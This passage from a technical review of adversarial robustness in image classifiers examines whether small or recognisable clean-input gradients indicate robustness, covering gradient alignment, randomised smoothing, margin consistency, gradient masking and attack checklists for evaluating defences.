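L_total = L + λ · Σ over classes c of (1 − cos(∇s_c(x), g(x, c)))

where s_c is the score of class c and g(x, c) is the direction in which the image x should change to look more like that class. They could have copied the targets from a robust network, as Chan and colleagues did in transferring robustness, but then any robustness might have come from adversarial training at one remove. Ganz and colleagues therefore used targets from other sources.

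The simplest targets point from the image x towards a representative r of the class, so that g = r − x. The representative was a single arbitrary training image, the average of the class's training images, or the nearest image in a sample from the class. A more principled target comes from a diffusion model, which estimates how to change a noisy image to make it more probable, either in general or as a member of a given class. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two estimates is the direction that makes the class more probable given the image:

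∇log p(c|x) = ∇log p(x|c) − ∇log p(x)

The table shows results for ResNet-18. All robust accuracies are measured under AutoAttack. The L2 budget is 0.5, and the L∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on STL, a dataset with larger images but only 5,000 labelled training examples.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 L2 | CIFAR-10 L∞ | STL clean | STL L2 | STL L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
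| Standard | 93.61% | 0% | 0% | 82.60% | 0% | 0% |
| Class-average targets | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% | 70.66% | 58.90% | 33.71% |
| Diffusion targets | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% | 74.79% | 65.96% | 43.53% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% | 54.99% | 46.04% | 23.33% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% | 54.90% | 46.33% | 28.30% |

On CIFAR-10, alignment gives much of the L2 robustness of adversarial training but a smaller share of its L∞ robustness. Ganz and colleagues suggest that this is because cosine similarity is a Euclidean measure. On STL, alignment clearly beats adversarial training, even with class-average targets, which need no diffusion model. This is partly because adversarial training does badly with as few examples as STL has. Weak adversarial training may also explain part of the gap for a vision transformer that Ganz and colleagues trained from scratch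 on CIFAR-10, where alignment with diffusion targets gave 61.02% L2 robustness and L2 adversarial training gave 42.99%.

Alignment can also add to the robustness that adversarial training provides. Combining the diffusion targets with TRADES raised L∞ robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.54% to 45.78%. In networks trained without perturbed images, robustness rose with the weight λ, and heavily perturbed images looked more like their target classes, though Ganz and colleagues judged this by eye.

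It is less clear whether recognisable gradients protect these networks. Training the gradients to point from every image towards one arbitrary picture of each class gave 46.63% L2 robustness on CIFAR-10, even though a single picture represents a class only crudely. With that target, or with the class average, the difference between the targets for two classes is the difference between their representatives, which is the same for every image. If a network matched these targets in length as well as direction, the gap between any two class scores would have the same gradient everywhere, as in a linear classifier. Some of the protection may therefore come from gradients that change slowly as the input changes, which would also fit the failure of the rapidly flipping edge gradients.

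Alignment seems harder to scale than the gradient-norm penalty. On CIFAR-100, the diffusion targets gave 29.25% L2 robustness, slightly below the 30.51% from adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the gains on TinyImageNet were small.

### Aligned gradients under randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier robust without shaping its gradients during training. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and averages the base network's predicted probabilities:

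f_smooth(x) = average of f(x + noise)

If the two highest average probabilities are p₁ and p₂, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the prediction. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.53. Unlike an AutoAttack score, this holds against every possible attack of that size, although in practice the probabilities are estimates from a finite number of noisy copies.

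Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 that had been trained on noisy images but never on adversarial ones. They then changed images step by step to raise the score of a chosen class, with an L2 budget of 40, far larger than in any normal attack. The resulting images resembled the chosen class, as they do for adversarially trained networks, while an unsmoothed standard network produced grainy versions of the original. With more noise, which makes the classifier more robust, the changes tended to form one coherent object instead of scattered features. Adversarially training the base network made no large difference to the images.

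Smoothing may itself produce some of this effect, because the gradient of a smoothed classifier is an average over noisy copies of the input, and averaging makes even a standard network's gradients look cleaner. Kaur and colleagues found that one noisy copy per step worked almost as well as 20, but their attack took 300 steps with fresh noise each time, so it still averaged over many copies. They also compared the pictures by eye. Still, recognisable gradients appear in networks made robust in different ways, whether by adversarial training, a gradient penalty or smoothing, so they are unlikely to be specific to training on adversarial examples.

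### What only adversarial training produces

The gradients of the two robust Swin-B models are almost the same on average, but one difference appears as soon as the input leaves the clean image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved 1,000 images gradually towards their attacked versions and measured each model along the way. The gradient norm and relative curvature rose in both models, but faster in the one trained with the penalty. The adversarially trained model had a slightly higher loss very close to the clean image and a lower one further out. This is to be expected, since adversarial training measures the loss away from the clean image and the penalty doesn't.

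Applying the penalty at PGD-perturbed images closed the gap in robustness, with 56.49% accuracy under AutoAttack. But that model started from the adversarially trained model and trained for only one more epoch, so most of its robustness came from adversarial training.

The two models also differ on the clean images they misclassify. In the adversarially trained model, gradient norms on clean images form two clusters, and the misclassified images fall mostly in the upper one. The model trained with the penalty has no such split, and many of its misclassified images have small gradients. The first-order theory doesn't predict this difference, because it treats adversarial training as a penalty on the gradient norm at every image, whether or not the model classifies it correctly. At least in this pair of models, large gradients on misclassified images therefore seem to come from adversarial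 training rather than from robustness in general.

The adversarially trained model's gradients contain more values extremely close to zero, and almost all of the excess is in the green channel. The effect is much weaker in the model trained with the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues speculate that it is related to green's role in digital photography, where camera sensors usually sample green more densely than red or blue, but they could not test this without the raw sensor data for ImageNet.

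They tested whether near-zero green gradients are useful by doubling the weight of the green channel in the gradient penalty. Clean accuracy fell from 77.74% to 77.38% and AutoAttack accuracy from 51.66% to 51.38%. The near-zero green gradients therefore seem to be a by-product of adversarial training. The test isn't conclusive, because a heavier penalty reduces green gradients in general, whereas adversarial training brings a particular set of them almost to zero and leaves the average gradient slightly larger than the penalty does.

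## Can clean gradients show that a model is robust?

Measuring a network's gradient on a clean image takes one forward and one backward pass, while a thorough attack can take thousands. A test of robustness that needed only clean gradients would therefore save a great deal of computing time. The evidence so far suggests an argument for one:

1. Robust models have small gradients on clean inputs.
2. This model has small gradients on clean inputs.
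3. So this model is robust.

The conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true. Healthy people have a normal temperature, but so do some sick people. For the argument to work, models with small clean gradients must be robust, which is the converse of the first premise. This could hold for most of the models researchers have compared and still fail for others.

### Evidence for the inference

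Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues make the strongest claim, that people can tell robust models from vulnerable ones "simply by looking at clean input gradients". On their five example ImageNet images, the L1 norm of the loss gradient was at least 64 in the standard networks and at most 29 in the robust ones. But the comparison included only networks with ordinary training and networks whose training made them robust, and none that had small gradients for some other reason.

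The best quantitative evidence comes from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who found that the average gradient norm of their CIFAR-10 networks predicted vulnerability, the share of images on which an attack can change the prediction, almost perfectly. The networks shared an architecture but were trained in six ways: with a penalty on the L1 or L2 norm of the loss gradient, on one-step L∞ or L2 attacks, with PGD training, or with a penalty on the differences between the classes' score gradients. Networks from all six groups fell on nearly the same curve, so knowing how a network was trained added little to the prediction from its gradient norm.

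This supports the converse, but only for a narrow group of models. The networks shared the same architecture, dataset, loss and preprocessing, and the attacks were very small. Other attacks gave essentially the same results, so masked gradients probably did not distort the curve. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes usable gradients, and that rescaling a network's weights can change its loss without changing its decisions.

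The result also depends on which images are used to measure the gradients. As training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. Test error kept falling, but average test loss began to rise at about epoch 40, and vulnerability closely followed the test loss. A developer who measured gradients only on training images would have concluded that the network was becoming more robust when it was becoming easier to fool.

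### Score gaps in robust networks

In a robust network, the scores on clean images can help identify the images whose classification an attacker could still change. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a network margin-consistent if ranking images by the gap between their two highest scores gives the same order as ranking them by their distance from the decision boundary.

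They prove that a network is margin-consistent exactly when, for every perturbation budget, some cut-off on the score gap separates the vulnerable images from the rest. Suppose, for example, that one image is 0.02 from the boundary and has a gap of 3, while another is 0.04 away and has a gap of 2. With a budget of 0.03, only the first is vulnerable, but any cut-off high enough to flag it also flags the second.

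Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 robust networks, using the FAB attack to estimate the distance to the boundary for each of 10,000 test images. They compared the rankings with the Kendall correlation, which is the share of image pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.75 means the rankings agree on 87.5% of pairs. The correlation was between 0.74 and 0.85 for all 13 CIFAR-100 networks and between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives results at an L∞ budget of 8/255 for a typical network, the one with the fewest false alarms, and the two CIFAR-10 networks outside that range.

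| Network | Kendall correlation | Robust images wrongly flagged when the cut-off catches 95% of vulnerable ones | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 23.2% | 36.9% |
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 12.4% | 28.9% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 82.6% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83.4% | 63.9% |

The last network is one of the most robust in the study, so robustness does not guarantee margin consistency. Both exceptions were trained with methods that directly increase the distance to the decision boundary, but two networks are too few to show that these methods are the cause.

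The linearised distance may explain why the score gap usually works. If the gap's gradient has a similar size on every image, ranking images by the gap alone gives almost the same order as ranking them by linearised distance. An upper limit on the gap's sensitivity does not guarantee that the gap ranks images by their distance from the boundary. If the gap can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, one image could be 0.1 from the boundary with a gap of 1 and another 0.3 away with a gap of 0.5, so the closer image would have the larger gap. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin-consistent networks also roughly preserve relative distances in the directions that lead to the boundary.

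None of this can identify a robust network. In a standard network, nearly every image is vulnerable at the usual budgets, so ranking them has little use. Checking for margin consistency also requires attacks. Once a network has passed that check, the gap can flag risky predictions with almost no extra computation, and attacking a small subset of images is enough to estimate robust accuracy. For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the distance from internal features. This raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62, but the additional network had to be trained on distances measured with an attack.

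*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to 143 microscope slides of lung tumours. It reports correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, but these appear to be between the score gap and a margin in the network's internal features, not between the score gap and distances in the image. Because the last layer is linear, the feature margin is the score gap divided by the size of the difference between two classes' weights. Even a high correlation between the two is therefore weak evidence of how far an attacker must change a slide image.

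### Changing the scale of the scores

As in the toy model, rescaling the scores can shrink the loss gradient without moving the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class network classifies an image correctly with a score gap of 4, and the gradient of that gap has an L2 norm of 2. The loss gradient then has a norm of 0.036, but multiplying both scores by ten shrinks it to about 10⁻¹⁶.

Multiplying the original scores by thirty makes the wrong class's probability too small to represent in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. PGD, which follows this gradient, then cannot move from its starting point, and the model would appear perfectly robust.

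Rescaling can also make a network's average gradient larger. If the original network misclassifies an image by a gap of 4, its loss gradient on that image is 1.96, and multiplying the scores by ten raises the gradient to 20. If the network made errors like this on 10% of images and correct predictions like the one above on the rest, rescaling would increase the average norm almost ninefold. A robust network can therefore have a large average loss gradient, so the argument's first premise is not strictly true either.

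Dividing the score gap by its gradient removes this problem. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin slack, λ, as the clean gap divided by the largest fall in the gap that the clean gradient predicts within the budget. For a given rival class, λ is the linearised distance divided by the budget, so a value above 1 means that the clean gradient predicts the gap will stay positive.

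They then write the gap that remains after an attack, in the same units, as

m = λ + κ − 1 − ρ

where κ is the amount by which a one-step attack falls short of the predicted fall, and ρ, the drift, is the further fall that an iterative attack achieves. The prediction survives if m is positive. In the toy model, an L∞ budget of 0.1 gives a predicted fall of 0.7 and a slack of 1/0.7 = 1.43. The scores are linear, so κ and ρ are zero and m is 0.43. Multiplying by 0.7 gives the gap of 0.3 that FGSM left.

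In a real network κ and ρ can be large, and neither can be calculated from the clean gradient. Huang and colleagues measured them in 42 pretrained image networks, each with a new linear classifier for 100 ImageNet classes. Under an attack with a small L2 budget of 0.25, a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its correct predictions after ten PGD steps but only 8.4% after 200. Another transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2.0 points when the number of steps rose from ten to 200.

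The share of images that survived ten attack steps did not predict which networks would collapse. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, compared with 0.811 for the median drift after ten steps. Drift under a weak attack can therefore be more informative than the share of images that survive it.

Images from a single network show the problem more directly. Huang and colleagues selected images in a DeiT3 ViT-B/16 for which λ was between 1 and 4 and the ten-step attack reduced the gap by an amount within 10% of the clean gradient's prediction. Where the one-step attack had achieved nearly all of that reduction, 91.7% of the images survived 200 steps. Where it had fallen well short and the later steps made up the difference, only 33.3% survived. The clean gradient had predicted the ten-step result well in both groups.

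Margin slack did separate robust networks from standard ones. Huang and colleagues compared four robust networks with standard networks of the same architectures, and the robust networks lost nothing between ten and 200 steps. Their median change in slack was between +4.27 and +39.18, while drift fell by at most 0.93. This makes slack better evidence of robustness than the loss gradient's norm, but it was tested on only four pairs at one small budget, so it may not always work.

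### Changing gradients without changing predictions

Another weakness of the gradient of a single class score is that it can change even when the model's probabilities don't. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every score changes each class-score gradient by the gradient of that function. The probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient all stay the same.

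In the toy model, the score gradients are (3, 0) for A and (0, −4) for B. Adding −3x₁ to both scores changes these gradients to (0, 0) and (−3, −4). A's gradient is now zero on every image, but the model is exactly as easy to fool as before because the gradient of the gap between the scores is still (3, 4). Adding 100x₁ instead changes A's gradient to (103, 0) and also leaves the gap's gradient unchanged.

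The same trick can change gradient-based explanations. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) adds the activations at one corner of the last pooling layer to every score. This radically changes the heat map from Grad-CAM, which uses score gradients to highlight parts of an image, but leaves the network's output probabilities unchanged. A recognisable class-score gradient is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the model's designer had any reason to produce one. In ordinary training, nobody deliberately adds the same function to every score, but the cross-entropy loss doesn't prevent a network from learning to do so.

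This shift doesn't affect loss gradients, but they can still be manipulated in other ways. Srinivas and Fleuret note that two networks can have almost the same loss values but very different loss gradients. For example, a ripple in the loss with a height of 0.001 and a wavelength of 0.00001 has a maximum slope of more than 600 but hardly changes the loss anywhere. The gradient at a single point can therefore be misleading whether it is large or small.

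### Staircases and masked gradients

Sampling gradients at many points near an image does not solve the problem. CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures gradient norms at random points around an input and uses them to estimate the steepest slope nearby. From this it estimates a distance within which no attack should succeed. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, defeats the score by putting a staircase function in front of an ordinary network:

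h(x) = ceil(c·x) / c

The staircase function rounds each pixel value up to one of a fixed number of levels. With c = 255, the rounding has almost no effect on ordinary digital images, so the network keeps its accuracy and vulnerability. But the function is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. CLEVER would therefore give the network a high robustness score, as it would for a constant function.

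CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, but a designer can meet that condition by replacing each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. A random sample could then land on a ramp and reveal a large gradient. If the ramps take up one millionth of the pixel range, a random 32×32 colour image has about a 0.3% chance of having any pixel value on one. The designer can make that chance as small as they want by narrowing the ramps.

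Goodfellow treats the staircase as an example of gradient masking, which can also come from noisy or badly directed gradients. Masking can happen by accident. If units in a network saturate, rounding can turn their tiny gradients into zero, and the person running the test gets no warning. An attacker who knows about the staircase can remove it, find adversarial examples for the underlying network, and then put the staircase back.

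Ordinary training seems to have produced a milder version of this in the standard ResNet-50 that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured. The few images that survived PGD had an average gradient norm of 0.03, but AutoAttack fooled the network even on those. The clean gradient and PGD both wrongly suggested robustness on the same images, so they should not be counted as independent evidence when they agree.

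In the two standard Swin transformers, PGD failed on 2–3% of images. The gradient norms on those images averaged 546 in Swin-B and 286 in Swin-L. These averages are well below the 3,983 and 2,453 on images where PGD succeeded, but far above typical values for robust networks. AutoAttack again reduced accuracy to zero. So gradients do not always vanish on images where PGD fails, at least on average.

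### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, from June 2026, describes networks that resist PGD without being much more robust. During training, each network picks a class at random, partly according to its own probabilities, and receives a reward if the class is correct, instead of learning directly from the correct label. Training this way is noisy and took 2,000 epochs instead of 100.

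The table shows the accuracy of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 under different attacks. APGD-CE is the part of AutoAttack that follows the cross-entropy gradient.

| Test | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 250 steps | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| APGD-CE | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

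The ordinary network did better under APGD-CE than under PGD, although APGD-CE is the stronger attack. The two tests therefore probably used different settings, but comparisons within a row are still informative. The large advantage under PGD almost disappears in the other three tests, so adversarial examples still exist close to the images, and PGD is bad at finding them.

The main reason is that the gradient's direction is unstable. During an attack on the ordinary network, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the steps reinforced one another. In the network trained by reinforcement learning, the similarity fell to about −0.2, so successive steps partly cancelled out. Its gradients during the attack were also much smaller, with a norm of about 0.1 compared with 0.6 in the ordinary network.

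On clean images, however, the average L2 gradient norm fell only from 2.16 to 1.95, or about 10%. Adversarial training reduces it by a factor of at least two or three in most available comparisons. The small drop was therefore a good reason to doubt the network's robustness, which PGD alone would have overstated. But misclassified images can dominate the average, so it may hide very small gradients on many correctly classified ones.

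A model with unstable gradients can still be truly robust. Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave 36.3% accuracy under APGD-CE and 32.4% under Square Attack, compared with 24.9% and 19.6% for adversarial training alone. The combined network also correctly classified 30.9% of the ordinary network's adversarial examples.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Even when a model is known to have had adversarial training, its clean gradients don't show that it is robust, because the training can fail. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly stops resisting PGD, a multi-step attack, but still resists the one-step attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that training with FGSM, a one-step attack, fails unless it adds random noise to each image before computing the attack.

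A network can pass both a one-step attack and a clean-gradient check yet still be fooled by an attack that takes smaller steps. Suppose the score gap is 1 at the clean image, −0.5 halfway to the edge of the budget, and 0.8 at the edge. FGSM jumps to the edge, where the prediction is correct. PGD takes smaller steps and can stop halfway, where the prediction is wrong. If the slope at the clean image predicts a fall of only 0.5 at the edge, the margin slack is 2, so the clean gradient also suggests that the image is safe.

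Real networks may still show signs of such a collapse in their clean gradients. But Huang and colleagues note that earlier researchers studied this instability through local linearity and curvature, which both describe how the gradient changes as the input moves away from the image. The most direct way to detect the collapse is to compare the model's accuracy under FGSM and PGD during training.

### Whether geometry ranks defences correctly

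Two small studies from 2026 tested whether geometric measurements rank defences correctly. In both, the authors conclude that geometry and robust accuracy can rank defences differently. Part of the difference, however, comes from how they compared the two.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST in three ways and recorded the path PGD took from each of 3,000 correctly classified images.

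| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, L∞ 0.1 | Accuracy under PGD, L∞ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The average loss rose similarly along the attack paths of the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this with the gap of almost 60 percentage points between their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2. But the reported paths used a budget of 0.1, at which the networks are almost equally robust, so we should expect similar losses. The loss might still distinguish the networks at the larger budget.

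The gradient's direction gives better support for Durgule's conclusion. At the first attack step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 in the network trained with the smaller budget and 0.198 in the other. Two networks with nearly the same robustness at the smaller budget can therefore differ greatly in gradient stability. The study used one small architecture and did not run AutoAttack.

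In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) compared 48 small, fully connected networks, each trained on 1,000 MNIST images. Three had standard training, and each of the other 45 trained on one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets (ε). FGSM moved every pixel by ε, while the attack they call L∞ moved the pixel with the largest gradient by ε and the others proportionally less. The third attack limited the L2 norm. They measured geometry by how far each attack moved an image's internal representation, relative to the typical distance between clean images.

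When each network was tested against the attack it had trained on, the L∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy, but at the larger budgets their representations moved the furthest. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that ranking the same defences by accuracy and by geometry can give opposite results. They also note that the attacks in the accuracy test are not equally strong. At the same ε, the standard network lost 23.2 points of accuracy under FGSM but only 5.5 under the L∞ attack, so the L∞-trained networks had an easier test.

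The disagreement disappears when all the networks face FGSM at the largest budget:

| Training | Accuracy lost | Movement of representation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| L∞ attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

The training methods rank in the same order on geometry and accuracy here, but the sizes of the differences do not match. Training on the L∞ attack reduced movement by over half as much as FGSM training did, but reduced lost accuracy by only about a quarter as much. The ranking is provisional because the study used no multi-step attacks and FGSM training can cause catastrophic overfitting. The geometric measure also requires perturbed images, so it could not replace attacks with a check on clean inputs.

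### Attacks to run alongside a clean-gradient check

A clean-gradient check works best for choosing which models to test further. If two models share a dataset, preprocessing and similar training, the one with much longer linearised distances is the better candidate for robustness. If the distances are much shorter than the budget, a single step along the gradient will often produce a misclassified image, which proves that the model is vulnerable at that image. Measurements at the clean image alone cannot prove that the model is robust there, because the rest of the allowed region remains untested.

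*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues that calls for attacks adapted to the defence, a diverse set of attacks, and evidence that they have converged. For a model with small clean gradients, this means at least the following tests:

- **More steps and restarts.** Accuracy should level off as the attack gets longer. For the 42 networks that Huang and colleagues tested, going from ten steps to 200 raised the attack time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours, which shows why evaluators are tempted to stop early.
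- **Larger budgets.** Accuracy should keep falling as the budget grows and eventually approach zero. If it levels off well above zero, the attack is probably failing. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks for masked gradients by running PGD with up to 200 steps and with budgets from 2/255 to 64/255.
- **An attack that uses no gradients.** *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) relies on AutoAttack partly because it includes Square Attack, which masked gradients cannot mislead. Square Attack is often weaker than a gradient attack on a network with usable gradients, so evaluators need both.
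- **Transferred examples.** Perturbations computed on a standard network with the same architecture exposed the classifiers trained by reinforcement learning. If they succeed more often than direct attacks on the model, the direct attacks are missing errors.
- **Attacks adapted to the model.** An evaluator should remove or approximate any staircase, average over any randomness, and use a loss that does not vanish when the scores are large.

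If a model fails any of these tests, it is not robust at that budget, however small its clean gradients are. A better attack could still defeat a model that passes them all, unless a method such as randomised smoothing provides a guarantee.
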